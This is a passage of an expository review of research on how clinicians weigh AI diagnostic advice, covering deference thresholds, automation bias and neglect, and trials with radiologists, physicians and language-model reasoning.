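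A second check is whether a simpler model fits the data as well. For the invented clinician, the obvious alternative is a constant switch rate of 53%, which ignores the clinician's own confidence. With 100 disagreements, the data would be about 200,000 times as probable under the fitted curve as under the constant rate. With 20, the ratio would be only about 12, a modest advantage for a curve with an extra parameter. Another alternative is a rule based only on the AI's stated confidence.

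Predicting a new clinician's choices is a harder test of a model than fitting choices already collected. Researchers can run this test by leaving one clinician out, fitting the model to the others and predicting the missing clinician's choices. Among the 100 clinicians with different sharp thresholds, the pooled curve would predict the average switch rate well but most individuals' choices badly. Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated two of their experiments with about 200 people in the UK and 200 in Asia. Confidence reduced activation in both places, with coefficients of −0.491 and −0.355, compared with −0.584 in the US. However, they fitted the model again in each region, which is an easier test than predicting the new participants' answers in advance.

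Changing the AI's accuracy tests whether a model has captured why a clinician makes these choices. If the threshold equals the clinician's estimate of the AI's accuracy, the model predicts that the threshold will rise as the clinician learns that the AI has improved. A fitted curve with a threshold of 0.77 makes no prediction about this change. Vodrahalli and colleagues made a similar change in the painting task by describing the same advice as 65%, 80% or 95% accurate. Most relationships held across the three groups, but the coefficient for prior belief in the source was −0.003, 0.223 and −0.222, respectively. A model fitted only to the 80% group would have mispredicted the effect of prior belief in the other two.

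### Fitting models that exist only as simulations

These checks are harder for the reinforcement-learning models described earlier because standard fitting methods require a likelihood, which is a formula for how probable a real clinician's choices are under given model settings. A researcher can simulate a clinician with a given test cost, memory and belief about the AI, but usually cannot write down that formula.

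Kangasrääsiö and colleagues avoid it with approximate Bayesian computation. Applied to clinicians, their method would work as follows:

1. The researcher specifies a plausible range for each unknown, such as the clinician's aversion to ordering a test.
2. The program picks a set of values, learns the best policy for them and simulates a clinician who follows it.
3. It measures how far the simulated behaviour is from the real clinician's, for example in switch rates and tests ordered at each level of confidence.
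4. It repeats this with other values and concentrates on those that come close to the real behaviour and are plausible given earlier research.

The result is a range of likely values for each unknown. One simulation of Kangasrääsiö and colleagues' menu-search model took several hours, because every new set of values requires a new policy. They therefore used a statistical model to predict which values were worth trying next.

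The researchers estimated hidden quantities, such as how long each look lasted, from the times at which people clicked on menu items. The estimates predicted behaviour better than values taken from earlier research, and models fitted to individuals did better overall than one fitted to the whole group. For clinicians, the choice of what to compare in the third step would be critical. Switch rates alone may not distinguish the effect of an expensive test from that of a forgotten finding, but the number of tests ordered might.

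### What a simulated clinician can validate

Simulations are useful for testing a method, but they provide evidence about clinicians only when fitted to clinicians' behaviour. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) presents a system for testing how psychologists might work with an AI that estimates the severity of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. The study ran 480,000 simulated decisions based on 276 recorded clinical interviews, using a program instead of psychologists to confirm, raise or lower the AI's estimate or defer the decision.

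Their main result is that acceptance rose by 22.9 percentage points when overriding the AI required an extra confirmation step. But the researchers wrote the rule that produced this increase. The program gives accepting the AI's risk estimate a starting weight of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on that estimate, and compares it with preset weights for raising or lowering the estimate. If it selects an override whose probability is below a set level, it changes the override to an acceptance. Because this rule can only turn overrides into acceptances, it will raise the acceptance rate whatever real psychologists would do.

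A simulated "safety" style of practice accepted the AI's estimate about 94% of the time and a "parsimony" style about 39%, again because the researchers had given them different preferences. The simulated psychologists' choices depend on the AI's output, the preset weights and chance. Because these psychologists have no diagnosis or confidence of their own, they have no deference threshold to estimate.

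The system can still reveal software faults, such as a button that fails or a decision that isn't recorded, because the program operates the same screen that a psychologist would use. Because the program's choices follow known rules, researchers can also test whether their analysis recovers those rules. They can also compare the AI's probabilities with the patients' questionnaire scores. After Cenacchi and colleagues adjusted the probabilities, the average calibration error for depression fell from 0.128 to 0.028, but the stress disorder predictions remained poorly calibrated because the data contained few cases.

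Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated clinicians are simple and warn against mistaking results from them for clinical benefit. They propose a small pilot with real clinicians. Researchers would then refit the program's settings to the observed choices and rerun the simulations.

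## How clinicians respond to image classifiers and risk scores

Clinicians who followed Bayes' rule would weight AI advice by its accuracy and discount the part of it that rests on evidence they had already used. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists do either. Their experiment suits the question because some of the radiologists judged the same patient both with and without the AI's prediction.

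### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues recruited most of their 227 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI prediction, or with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each of 14 findings.

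The researchers used three designs.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Read 60 patients once, 15 in each condition |
| 2 | 33 | Read 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI, then again with it |

Design 1 shows whether the AI improves accuracy on average. Designs 2 and 3 also show how one radiologist's opinion of one patient changes. The gaps in design 2 were meant to make the radiologists forget their earlier predictions, and the researchers found no sign that those predictions still influenced them.

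For each finding, the radiologists set a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Many such findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against a panel of five chest specialists, counting a finding as present if the average of the specialists' probabilities exceeded 50%. The results were similar with other definitions of the standard, and paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

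CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the curve. This is the chance that a patient with the finding gets a higher probability than a patient without it. CheXpert scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' scored 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy.

The radiologists did not achieve that gain. The AI's prediction narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by about 18%, but did not improve their average accuracy. The clinical history did bring their probabilities about 4% closer to the panel's verdict.

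Average accuracy was flat because the AI's predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. Seeing a prediction made the radiologists more accurate when the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it among those who had been confident that nothing was there. These losses would not have occurred if the radiologists had updated their estimates correctly.

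### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of belief updating:

log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(own odds)

A clinician who follows Bayes' rule has b and d both equal to 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what they have already seen. If b is smaller than d, the clinician gives the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

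It is hard to work out how much the AI's prediction should have changed each radiologist's estimate, since nobody can observe what a radiologist noticed on an X-ray. The researchers instead used the probabilities that each radiologist gave without the AI. They then trained a machine-learning model to estimate how likely a finding was, given both those probabilities and the AI's, and compared three versions of the updating rule.

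| What the radiologist is assumed to do | b | d | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allow for the overlap, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allow for the overlap and for the patient's other findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The first version fits much better than the others, which suggests the radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI's prediction about a quarter of its proper weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading (correlation neglect), although both came from the same X-ray.

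The size of the first error is easier to see in the illustrative embolism case. A clinician with these weights who starts at 0.80 would still put the probability of embolism at 0.68 after the output "no embolism", when Bayes' rule gives 0.41. If the two possible errors are equally bad, the odds at this clinician's deference threshold are

(a/(1 − a))^(b/d)

where a is the AI's accuracy. With an accuracy of 0.85, the threshold is about 0.63 instead of 0.85. This borrows weights from chest X-rays for a different disease and a different kind of output, so it illustrates the scale of the effect and does not estimate anyone's threshold for embolism.

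Underweighting alone would make the AI less useful but not harmful. The radiologist would adjust their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, so any resulting change of decision would be an improvement. Correlation neglect can shift the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow on one patient's scan puts the probability at 60%. The AI returns 30%. Taken alone, this is mild evidence for the finding because it is above the 20% base rate. But if the AI usually gives much higher probabilities when such a shadow is a real abnormality, 30% is evidence against it. The radiologist should then lower their estimate, but may raise it if they neglect the correlation.

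The radiologists made this mistake. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how correlation neglect should affect them. In the table, a negative change means the radiologist's probability moved closer to the panel's verdict.

| Predicted effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed change | Change with correct updating |
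|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, but no further than is justified | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The average is flat because the improvement in the first row almost exactly offsets the losses in the other two. Weighting the last column by each row's share implies that correct updating would have brought the radiologists about 0.08 closer to the panel, a large gain when their average distance from it was 0.22.

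The exact weights are less certain than the direction of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything they and the AI both saw. The estimate of b also doubles in the third version of the model, but stays well below 1. The finding that uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate does not depend on these assumptions, because it comes from comparing readings with and without the AI.

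### Assigning cases to the AI or to the radiologist

If radiologists misuse some predictions, a hospital might do better to withhold those. Agarwal and colleagues considered a system that uses the AI's output to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding, and then varied the dollar cost of a miss.

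If missing a cloudy area in the lungs costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, the share of cases that should go to a radiologist grows to 51%, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its prediction helps radiologists, but they remain less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI is unsure, radiologists are more accurate without its prediction. Assigning cases in the most accurate way reduces errors and saves about $4.90 per case compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided.

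The conclusion that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI" depends on the mistakes they now make when updating on its predictions. If they updated correctly, the best system would show them the prediction in many more cases. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training or longer experience could correct these mistakes.

The analysis assumes that radiologists would read cases the same way if they knew the AI passed on only those it could not classify confidently, but they might not. It also considers one finding at a time, while a real X-ray may show several, and it leaves out the legal and regulatory obstacles to full automation.

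Large trials of AI in practice have had more encouraging results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. MASAI compared two ways of organising a screening service and does not show how one radiologist combines a prediction with their own opinion, so its results do not contradict those of Agarwal and colleagues.

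### The same accuracy from an AI and from a familiar test

The radiologists might have underweighted CheXpert because they were unsure how accurate it was. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, reduced that uncertainty by telling physicians how accurate an AI tool was and comparing the tool with a test they already used. The participants were 372 Danish primary care physicians, from about a fifth of the country's clinics. Each read six written cases of suspected urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result and made the estimate and decision again.

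Some physicians received a result from a urine dipstick, a strip that changes colour in the presence of white blood cells. The others received one from a hypothetical AI tool that predicts the laboratory result from the patient's records and the dipstick. The researchers assigned the dipstick and the AI tool the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (60%), so a positive result from either should double the odds of infection and a negative one should divide them by three.

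Physicians shown dipstick results changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and those shown the AI's results changed theirs by 41% less. Much of the gap came from physicians who ignored the AI. About 34% of those shown the AI's results changed their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% of those shown the dipstick's.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much weight the physicians gave each kind of result, where 1 is the correct weight.

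| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Dipstick | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| AI | 0.87 | 0.55 |

A positive AI result multiplied the physicians' estimated odds of infection by about 1.8, and a negative one divided them by about the same amount, although the negative result should have counted for more. Even physicians who used the AI gave its negative results too little weight, though they gave its positive results as much weight as the dipstick's. Huang and colleagues suggest that medical training explains why physicians treated the two tests differently, since doctors learn that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection but have no such rule for a new AI tool.

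The mistake affected treatment. After a negative result, physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned prescription if the result came from the AI. They may have needed to know what a negative result implied for the patient, as well as the AI's sensitivity and specificity.

In a second stage, physicians saw three more cases with results from both the AI and the dipstick. The researchers told some of them that the AI had already used the dipstick result, which made the separate result redundant, and told the rest that it had not. Both groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount. In another comparison using cases with a low probability of infection, adding a redundant positive dipstick result to a positive AI result nearly doubled prescribing.

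This is clearer evidence of correlation neglect than the radiology experiment provided, because the researchers created the overlap and explained it to the physicians. More than 75% of the physicians thought it was important to see the dipstick result separately, but fewer than 30% believed they could interpret it better than the AI.

The weakness of the Danish experiment is that the AI did not exist, so physicians had never used it or seen it succeed. Some of those who ignored it might use a real product once they knew it. Physicians who used the AI's advice tended to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it, while those who ignored it more often expressed distrust or complained that they could not see how it worked. None mentioned liability, possibly because Danish authorities rarely sanction individual doctors. Physicians in countries with more malpractice litigation might respond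 differently.

### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Both experiments found that clinicians gave AI too little weight, but earlier evidence suggested the opposite. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a simulated AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The study became a standard example of automation bias. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy in such experiments fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but considers the evidence provisional because it comes from single studies or designs with important limitations. Unless radiologists record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, a wrong final answer does not show that they abandoned a correct one.

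In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper and colleagues (2025) recorded first diagnoses from 223 dermatologists. When the first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologists switched only about 10% of the time.

The two results are compatible because one concerns cases where the AI was wrong and the other concerns cases where it was right. To tell whether clinicians can distinguish good advice from bad, researchers need to know how often the same clinicians follow each. Two studies of real AI systems report enough detail to calculate both rates, at least roughly.

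In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear, nose and throat doctors diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums as showing a perforation with chronic infection, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs in a new order, this time seeing an AI's answer but not its confidence. The AI was right on 95 of the 100.

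The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings, and they adopted the AI's answer in 395 of these, or 79.2%. Based on the published counts, they accepted about 84% to 87% of the correct contrary advice and 25% to 33% of the incorrect contrary advice. These are ranges because Yi and colleagues do not report how often the doctor and the AI were both wrong but gave different diagnoses.

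Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, gave 22 endoscopists the harder task of looking for early cancer or precancerous changes in 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the lower gullet changes. The endoscopists watched half of the videos first without the AI and then with it, and the other half in the reverse order. The AI marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay.

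The study's published table of 1,034 decisions implies that the AI was right in 85% of them. If its output is treated as a yes or no, the endoscopists initially disagreed with it 310 times and switched to its answer in 106 of those cases (34%). They switched in 36% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 29% of those where it was wrong, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to follow.

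The next table shows the same calculation for each level of experience. The last row shows what the result would have been if the clinicians had adopted the AI's diagnosis every time they disagreed with it.

| | Ear: professors | Ear: senior residents | Ear: junior residents | Barrett's: experts | Barrett's: non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 79% | 65% | 54% | 71% | 68% |
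| Disagreements with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 | 75 | 235 |
| Switch rate | 66% | 84% | 80% | 28% | 36% |
| Right after seeing the advice | 78% | 89% | 79% | 39% | 46% |
| Right if they had always switched | 80–83% | 87–90% | 89–93% | 76% | 78% |

A high switch rate can still mean underreliance. The junior residents adopted the AI's answer in four out of five disagreements, but always adopting it would have given them 24 to 32 more correct diagnoses out of 236. When they rejected the advice, they were right only 17% of the time. The professors rejected a third of the advice with almost no loss of accuracy. In the Barrett's study, both groups would have done much better if they had always followed the AI.

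Neither study isolates the effect of the advice. The ear doctors always read the photographs first without the AI and then with it, so memory or practice could explain some of the improvement. Their judgement also varied over time. In 33 readings, a doctor gave the right diagnosis at first but a wrong one later, even though the AI then showed the right one. The photographs were probably easier than usual too, because the researchers included only those on which two specialists fully agreed.

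In the Barrett's study, Roser and colleagues attribute the rejection of correct advice to algorithm aversion. Some of it might have come from ordinary inconsistency, as in the ear study. The expert figures also need caution, because the article lists four experts but the number of expert decisions would fit six people watching 47 videos each.

### Why the results point both ways

The same clinicians can look overreliant or underreliant, depending on how much of the advice in an experiment is wrong. In the Barrett's study, the AI was right in 77% of its disagreements with clinicians. At the acceptance rates observed there, clinicians would wrongly reject its advice about 49 times in 100 disagreements and wrongly accept it about 7 times. If the AI had been right in only 30% of disagreements, the same rates would give about 19 wrong rejections and 20 wrong acceptances. In the mammography experiment,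 30% of the suggestions were wrong. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* tested written advice that was wrong in 11 of 21 cases, so even occasional trust in the AI would have produced many wrong acceptances. The ear AI was wrong on only 5% of photographs.

The AI's accuracy relative to the clinician's also changes what a switch rate means. A junior resident who is right 54% of the time has good reason to follow an AI that is right 95% of the time. An endoscopist who is right 69% of the time has less reason to follow one that is right 85% of the time, though still enough to follow it in most disagreements. The residents therefore should have switched more often than the endoscopists, which partly explains why their switch rate was 79% and the endoscopists' was 34%. Accuracy can't explain the whole difference, because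 the endoscopists accepted so little of the advice that was right.

People may be reluctant to change a judgement they have already given, particularly if they gave it moments earlier. The dermatologists rarely switched after recording a diagnosis, while the ear doctors had three months between readings. But Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of readings affected accuracy, even though some of their radiologists read every case without the AI first and others read in varying orders. No study has compared an immediate second reading with one months later while keeping the AI and the cases the same, so the effect of the delay is unknown.

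When researchers simulate the AI's advice, they can put errors on cases that a real system would probably get right, and a clinician who trusts the AI gets no warning. A real system is often less accurate on the cases that clinicians find hard, and its output may show signs of this. In the Barrett's study, the overlay was steady in 82% of the changes that corrected a mistake but in only 37.5% of those that introduced one, so a flickering overlay was a clue that the advice might be wrong.

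Expertise has a more consistent effect on how often clinicians switch than on how well they choose. The ear professors switched less than the residents, and the Barrett's experts less than the non-experts. Experienced dermatologists were also less responsive to advice in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues. Some of this reluctance to switch is appropriate, since experts are more often right. The professors lost little accuracy by rejecting advice, but the Barrett's experts accepted 28% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice, which suggests they could not tell the two apart. These comparisons involve only three professors and a few Barrett's experts.

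Experience matters less in larger samples. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of their data by Yu and colleagues (2024), in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists benefited from the AI. About 48% of the radiologists improved with it. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Martin, which found that radiologists with a more accurate view of their own ability gained more. Calibration may therefore predict who uses AI well better than seniority does, as expected from the deference threshold calculation. Among the Danish physicians, use of the AI was unrelated to age or gender but more common in clinics that held more video and email consultations.

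### Which studies can estimate a deference threshold

Few of these studies recorded both own confidence and the final choice for each case, as a threshold estimate requires.

| Study | Clinicians and AI | Judgement without AI | What the results allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 radiologists, real AI | Probability for the same patient, in designs 2 and 3 | A threshold estimate |
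| Huang and colleagues | 372 primary care physicians, hypothetical AI | Probability just before the advice | A threshold estimate |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, simulated AI | None | Accuracy with right and wrong advice |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | Diagnosis before the advice | A switch rate |
| Yi and colleagues | 13 ear, nose and throat doctors, real AI | Diagnosis three months earlier | A switch rate |
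| Roser and colleagues | 22 endoscopists, real AI | Diagnosis and confidence in a separate round | A switch rate, because the article gives only average confidence |

For the radiology data, the researchers would need a separate threshold for each level of the AI's stated probability. They would also have to allow for the radiologists' view that a missed finding is about twice as bad as a false alarm. That view affects the radiologists' recommendations but not their stated probabilities.

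The Danish results are simpler to convert because the AI's output was only positive or negative. If physicians gave full weight to their own starting estimate, a weight of 0.55 on the AI's negative results means that a negative result would lead them to think an infection unlikely only if they had been less than about 65% sure of it beforehand. The correct threshold was 75%. The same calculation for the dipstick gives about 77%.

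That 65% threshold is an average over two kinds of physician and may describe few of them. The one-third of physicians who ignored the AI would keep their diagnosis at any confidence above 50%, so the rest must have had a threshold above 65% on average. Six cases per physician are enough to identify those who ignored the AI, but too few to estimate each physician's threshold precisely.

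## How clinicians respond to diagnostic reasoning from language models

The Danish physicians saw a single word, positive or negative, and could judge it only by the tool's stated accuracy. A language model returns several ranked diagnoses with reasons for each, and it responds when the clinician objects. The ranked list, the reasons and the responses all affect when a clinician should defer.

### What an argued differential adds

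The two-diagnosis formula assumed that either the clinician or the AI was right. With a longer differential diagnosis, both can be wrong. Suppose there are five candidates, and both the clinician's doubts and the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four. If the clinician's own confidence is p, the AI's accuracy is a, and the AI puts a different diagnosis first, the two leading candidates have these weights:

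clinician's diagnosis: p × (1 − a)/4

AI's diagnosis: (1 − p)/4 × a

The factors of four cancel, so the AI's diagnosis is still more probable than the clinician's whenever p is below a. But if p is 0.50 and a is 0.57, the AI's diagnosis has a probability of only 43%, the clinician's has 33%, and the other three total 24%. Switching to the AI's diagnosis is better than keeping the first one, but there is more reason to do another test than there would be with two candidates.

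Clinicians rarely spread their doubts evenly across the alternative diagnoses. They should switch to the AI's diagnosis more readily than the formula implies if it was already second on their list, and less readily if they had good grounds for excluding it. An AI can also help by naming a disease the clinician never thought of, even when its first choice is wrong.

If the AI's reasons point to an overlooked finding, the clinician can check it and revise the probability of the diagnosis. An argument's persuasiveness alone is informative only if the AI is more persuasive when it is right. In the illustrative embolism case, if a persuasive argument accompanies 80% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, a persuasive case for "no embolism" lowers the probability of embolism from 41% to 35%. If right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, the probability should stay at 41%. Sánchez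 considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

### A trial with deliberate errors

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of how physicians respond to wrong advice from ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources.

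The 22 physicians in the control group received unaltered recommendations, while the 22 in the treatment group received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's public record, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

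The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives the scoring. The researchers converted each case's points into a percentage.

| What the physician gave | Points |
|---|---|
| Three possible diagnoses | 1 for each plausible one |
| Findings for and against each diagnosis | 1 if partly correct, 2 if fully correct |
| A single top diagnosis | 1 if reasonable, 2 if the most correct |
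| Up to three next steps | 1 if partly correct, 2 if fully correct |

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The control group averaged 84.9% and the treatment group 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the control group averaged 90.5% and the treatment group 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

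These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because only half of the treatment group's cases contained errors. If the treatment group did as well as the control group on the other three cases, it lost about 28 points on the flawed ones. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the rest were unaffected, those who read the flawed advice lost about 40 points. The scoring makes these figures larger, because a physician who makes one wrong diagnosis can also lose points for evidence and next steps.

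### Automation bias or wrong information

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the result shows the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. A physician might have done just as badly after reading the same errors in a colleague's referral letter. The trial cannot rule this out because every participant received advice from the same source.

Adding a third group, who read the same flawed recommendations but believe a human specialist wrote them, would decide the matter. If that group also loses 14 points, the AI label adds nothing, and Zwaan and colleagues are right. If it loses less, the difference measures how much more advice influences clinicians when they believe it came from an AI.

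A fourth group, given no advice, would help separate the harm of wrong recommendations from the benefit of right ones. The 14-point gap combines the two, because only the control group received right recommendations in all six cases. If unaided physicians scored 73%, the flawed set of recommendations would not have lowered scores on average, whereas if they scored 85%, the whole gap would reflect harm from the wrong recommendations. This group would also show how many physicians could reach the right diagnosis from the case alone, and so whether those who followed the AI neglected evidence they could have used.

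Results from other trials cannot fill the gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* examines access to a language model among 60 AI-trained physicians, but they were not randomised alongside the 44. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials. In one, a language model did not significantly improve clinical reasoning. In the other, 92 physicians managed cases better with GPT-4 but took longer.

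Experiments that changed only the supposed source of advice support Zwaan and colleagues. The dermatologists tested by Vodrahalli and colleagues improved by the same amount whether they believed the advice came from an AI or from people, and the participants in van Maanen and colleagues' X-ray experiment accepted both about equally often. But neither experiment presented a differential diagnosis with reasons, and fluent reasons might matter more when readers believe they came from an AI with wide medical knowledge. The Qazi trial is good evidence that wrong advice from a language model can mislead trained physicians. This is worrying for patients whatever the mechanism, but the choice of remedy depends on it. The same team has since tested behavioural nudges in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

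### Reasons that persuade

In an August 2026 *Radiology* study, Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital examined how the quality of a model's reasons affects radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* gives the design and main results. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans, with help from one of two systems. GPT-5 received clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right 76% of the time. GPT-4o received the clinical details and the images, and was right 27% of the time. Because the systems differed in both model and input, the gap does not show how much the descriptions alone contributed.

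Readers used the advice better when the model's confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82) and when they had more expertise (odds ratio 2.06). The quality of the reasons had two opposite effects.

| | Odds of rejecting a right suggestion | Odds of accepting a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality reasons | × 0.79 | × 1.71 |
| More expert reader | Not given | × 0.54 |
| More confident reader | Not given | × 0.80 |

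In one case, GPT suggested the wrong tumour for a mass in the chest wall and gave reasons that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, GPT correctly suggested a rare fungal infection and gave reasons that scored 5. Three of five readers had started with the wrong diagnosis, and all five ended with the correct one.

Whether better reasons help overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose, hypothetically, that readers reject 30% of right suggestions and accept 40% of wrong ones. According to the odds ratios, better reasons would lower rejection of right suggestions to 25% but raise acceptance of wrong ones to 53%. If each of these errors leads to one wrong diagnosis, better reasons would prevent more wrong diagnoses than they cause only when more than about 74% of suggestions are right. GPT-5 would be just above that threshold and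 GPT-4o far below it.

Song and colleagues suggest that expertise may protect readers against persuasive but wrong reasons. Their study had only ten readers, so it provides little evidence about how much experts differ from one another.

A model's reasoning can also expose its errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists received GPT-4's advice, with its mistakes uncorrected, in different formats. As *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes, one group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate.

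These results are compatible with Song's. Step-by-step reasoning gives the reader specific claims to check against the scan, so a false one may stand out. Explanations rated highly for quality contain fewer obvious flaws, and a reader who finds none has less reason to doubt the conclusion.

Physicians do seem unwilling to rely on a model's answer when they find its reasoning bad. Participants in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), discussed below, saw only an answer and its sources, but physicians in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) judged the reasoning itself. In 50 cases they rejected the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model because it was circular or contained invented facts, and in 49 of those they did not rank its answer first. They preferred o3's reasoning in 265 cases but ranked its answer first in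 only 58% of them. These rankings record what physicians said they would rely on, which may differ from what they would do with a patient.

### How often advice corrects and how often it misleads

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a system that combines a medical language model with searches of the research literature. PULSE generates several lists of diagnoses for a case, merges them, looks up articles on the leading candidates and revises its ranking. The researchers used 82 difficult endocrinology cases, most involving rare diseases, and asked physicians for one main diagnosis and three alternatives.

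PULSE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases and in its top four in 79%. A senior specialist scored 66% and 83% on the same measures, and five junior specialists averaged 35% and 58%. The junior specialists then reviewed PULSE's output and diagnosed each case again.

The five specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses. Their accuracy figures suggest that it was not rare for them to give up a right diagnosis when PULSE was wrong, although Huang, Ling and colleagues say it was. If they had corrected just 35% of their errors and kept every right diagnosis, their average accuracy would have been about 58%, but none finished above 56%. The individual scores imply that they abandoned between 16% and 39% of their right first diagnoses.

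The dermatology study mentioned above, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had a much better ratio. Its 46 physicians made 736 decisions before and after seeing the answer from a system called CORA and the sources it cited.

| | PULSE, five junior specialists | CORA, 46 dermatology physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the advice | 35% on average | 71% |
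| Right after the advice | 48% to 56% | 83% |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 35% to 47% | 51% (110 of 215) |
| Right first answers abandoned | 16% to 39%, by calculation | 4% (23 of 521) |

These rates depend on the clinicians, the AI and the cases together, so they cannot be used to rank the two groups of physicians. PULSE's first diagnosis was wrong in 43% of cases, which gave the specialists many chances to be misled. The dermatologists also started with the right answer far more often, and physicians who know why their answer is right have better grounds for rejecting wrong advice.

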